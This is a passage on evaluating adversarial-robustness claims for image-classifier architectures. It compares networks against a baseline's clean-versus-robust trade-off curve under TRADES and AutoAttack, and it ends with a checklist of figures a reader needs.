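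Suppose a baseline reaches 88% clean and 44% robust accuracy at $\beta=1$, 86% and 48% at $\beta=3$, and 83% and 51% at $\beta=6$. Three modified networks each have one published result. The table compares each network's robust accuracy with the baseline's at the same clean accuracy, estimated by linear interpolation between the baseline's points. All the figures are invented.

| Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Baseline at equal clean accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
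|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 86 | 50 | 48 | +2 |
| C | 87 | 45 | 46 | −1 |

Compared only with the baseline at $\beta=1$, networks A and B both gain 6 points of robust accuracy, and C gains 1. Compared with the baseline's full trade-off curve, A is no better than a baseline with a different $\beta$, B is a real improvement, and C is worse. The straight lines between baseline points are a fair standard because choosing at random between two baseline networks for each image would match them on average. The true curve often lies above these lines, so confirming a small lead requires another baseline run at an intermediate $\beta$.

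The same test works on Gonçalves and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Without any module, plain adversarial training gives 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and TRADES gives 84.02% and 46.98%. The line between these two results gives 46.05% robust accuracy at 84.37% clean accuracy. A3 with plain adversarial training has that same clean accuracy and 47.28% robust accuracy, which is 3.0 points above plain adversarial training alone but only 1.2 points above the line. With plain adversarial training, five of the seven other methods have lower clean and robust accuracy than TRADES alone.

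Gonçalves and colleagues also switched A3 off after training. The network then had 85.11% clean accuracy and 46.72% under AutoAttack, so 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained under AutoAttack came from A3's effect on training. Switching the module on added the other 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7. It added 7.1 points under PGD-20, so it accounts for most of the PGD-20 gain that disappears under AutoAttack.

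A network that beats the baseline on both clean and robust accuracy lies above the baseline's trade-off curve, provided that curve slopes downward. RobustResNet-A1 beats Huang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 on both. But better training can shift the baseline's whole curve, as Zhong's WRN-28-10 suggests, so both networks need the same training before the gain can be attributed to architecture.

A single score that combines clean and robust accuracy can't replace the trade-off curve. Yanyun Wang and colleagues rank methods by the plain average of the two accuracies and by their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower one. On the ResNet-18 curve that Zhang and colleagues traced with TRADES, the plain average rises from 58.9 at $\beta=0.1$ to 66.7 at $\beta=2$, with no change in architecture. From $\beta=2$ to $\beta=5$, the plain average falls to 66.2 while the harmonic mean rises from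 61.6 to 62.5, so which of these two settings ranks higher depends on the score used.

### The numbers a reader needs

To judge a claimed gain over a ResNet or ResNeXt baseline, a reader needs at least:

- clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for both networks, with the perturbation limit and the number of test images, plus a tailored attack if the new part is random or disrupts gradients;
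- the number of weights and the multiply-adds per image for both networks;
- the training method, number of epochs and any extra images, which should be the same for both;
- the average and spread over at least three runs, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint;
- the baseline's results at three or more values of $\beta$, covering the new network's clean accuracy;
- the clean accuracy of both architectures after normal training, which separates the cost of robust training from the cost of the architecture change.
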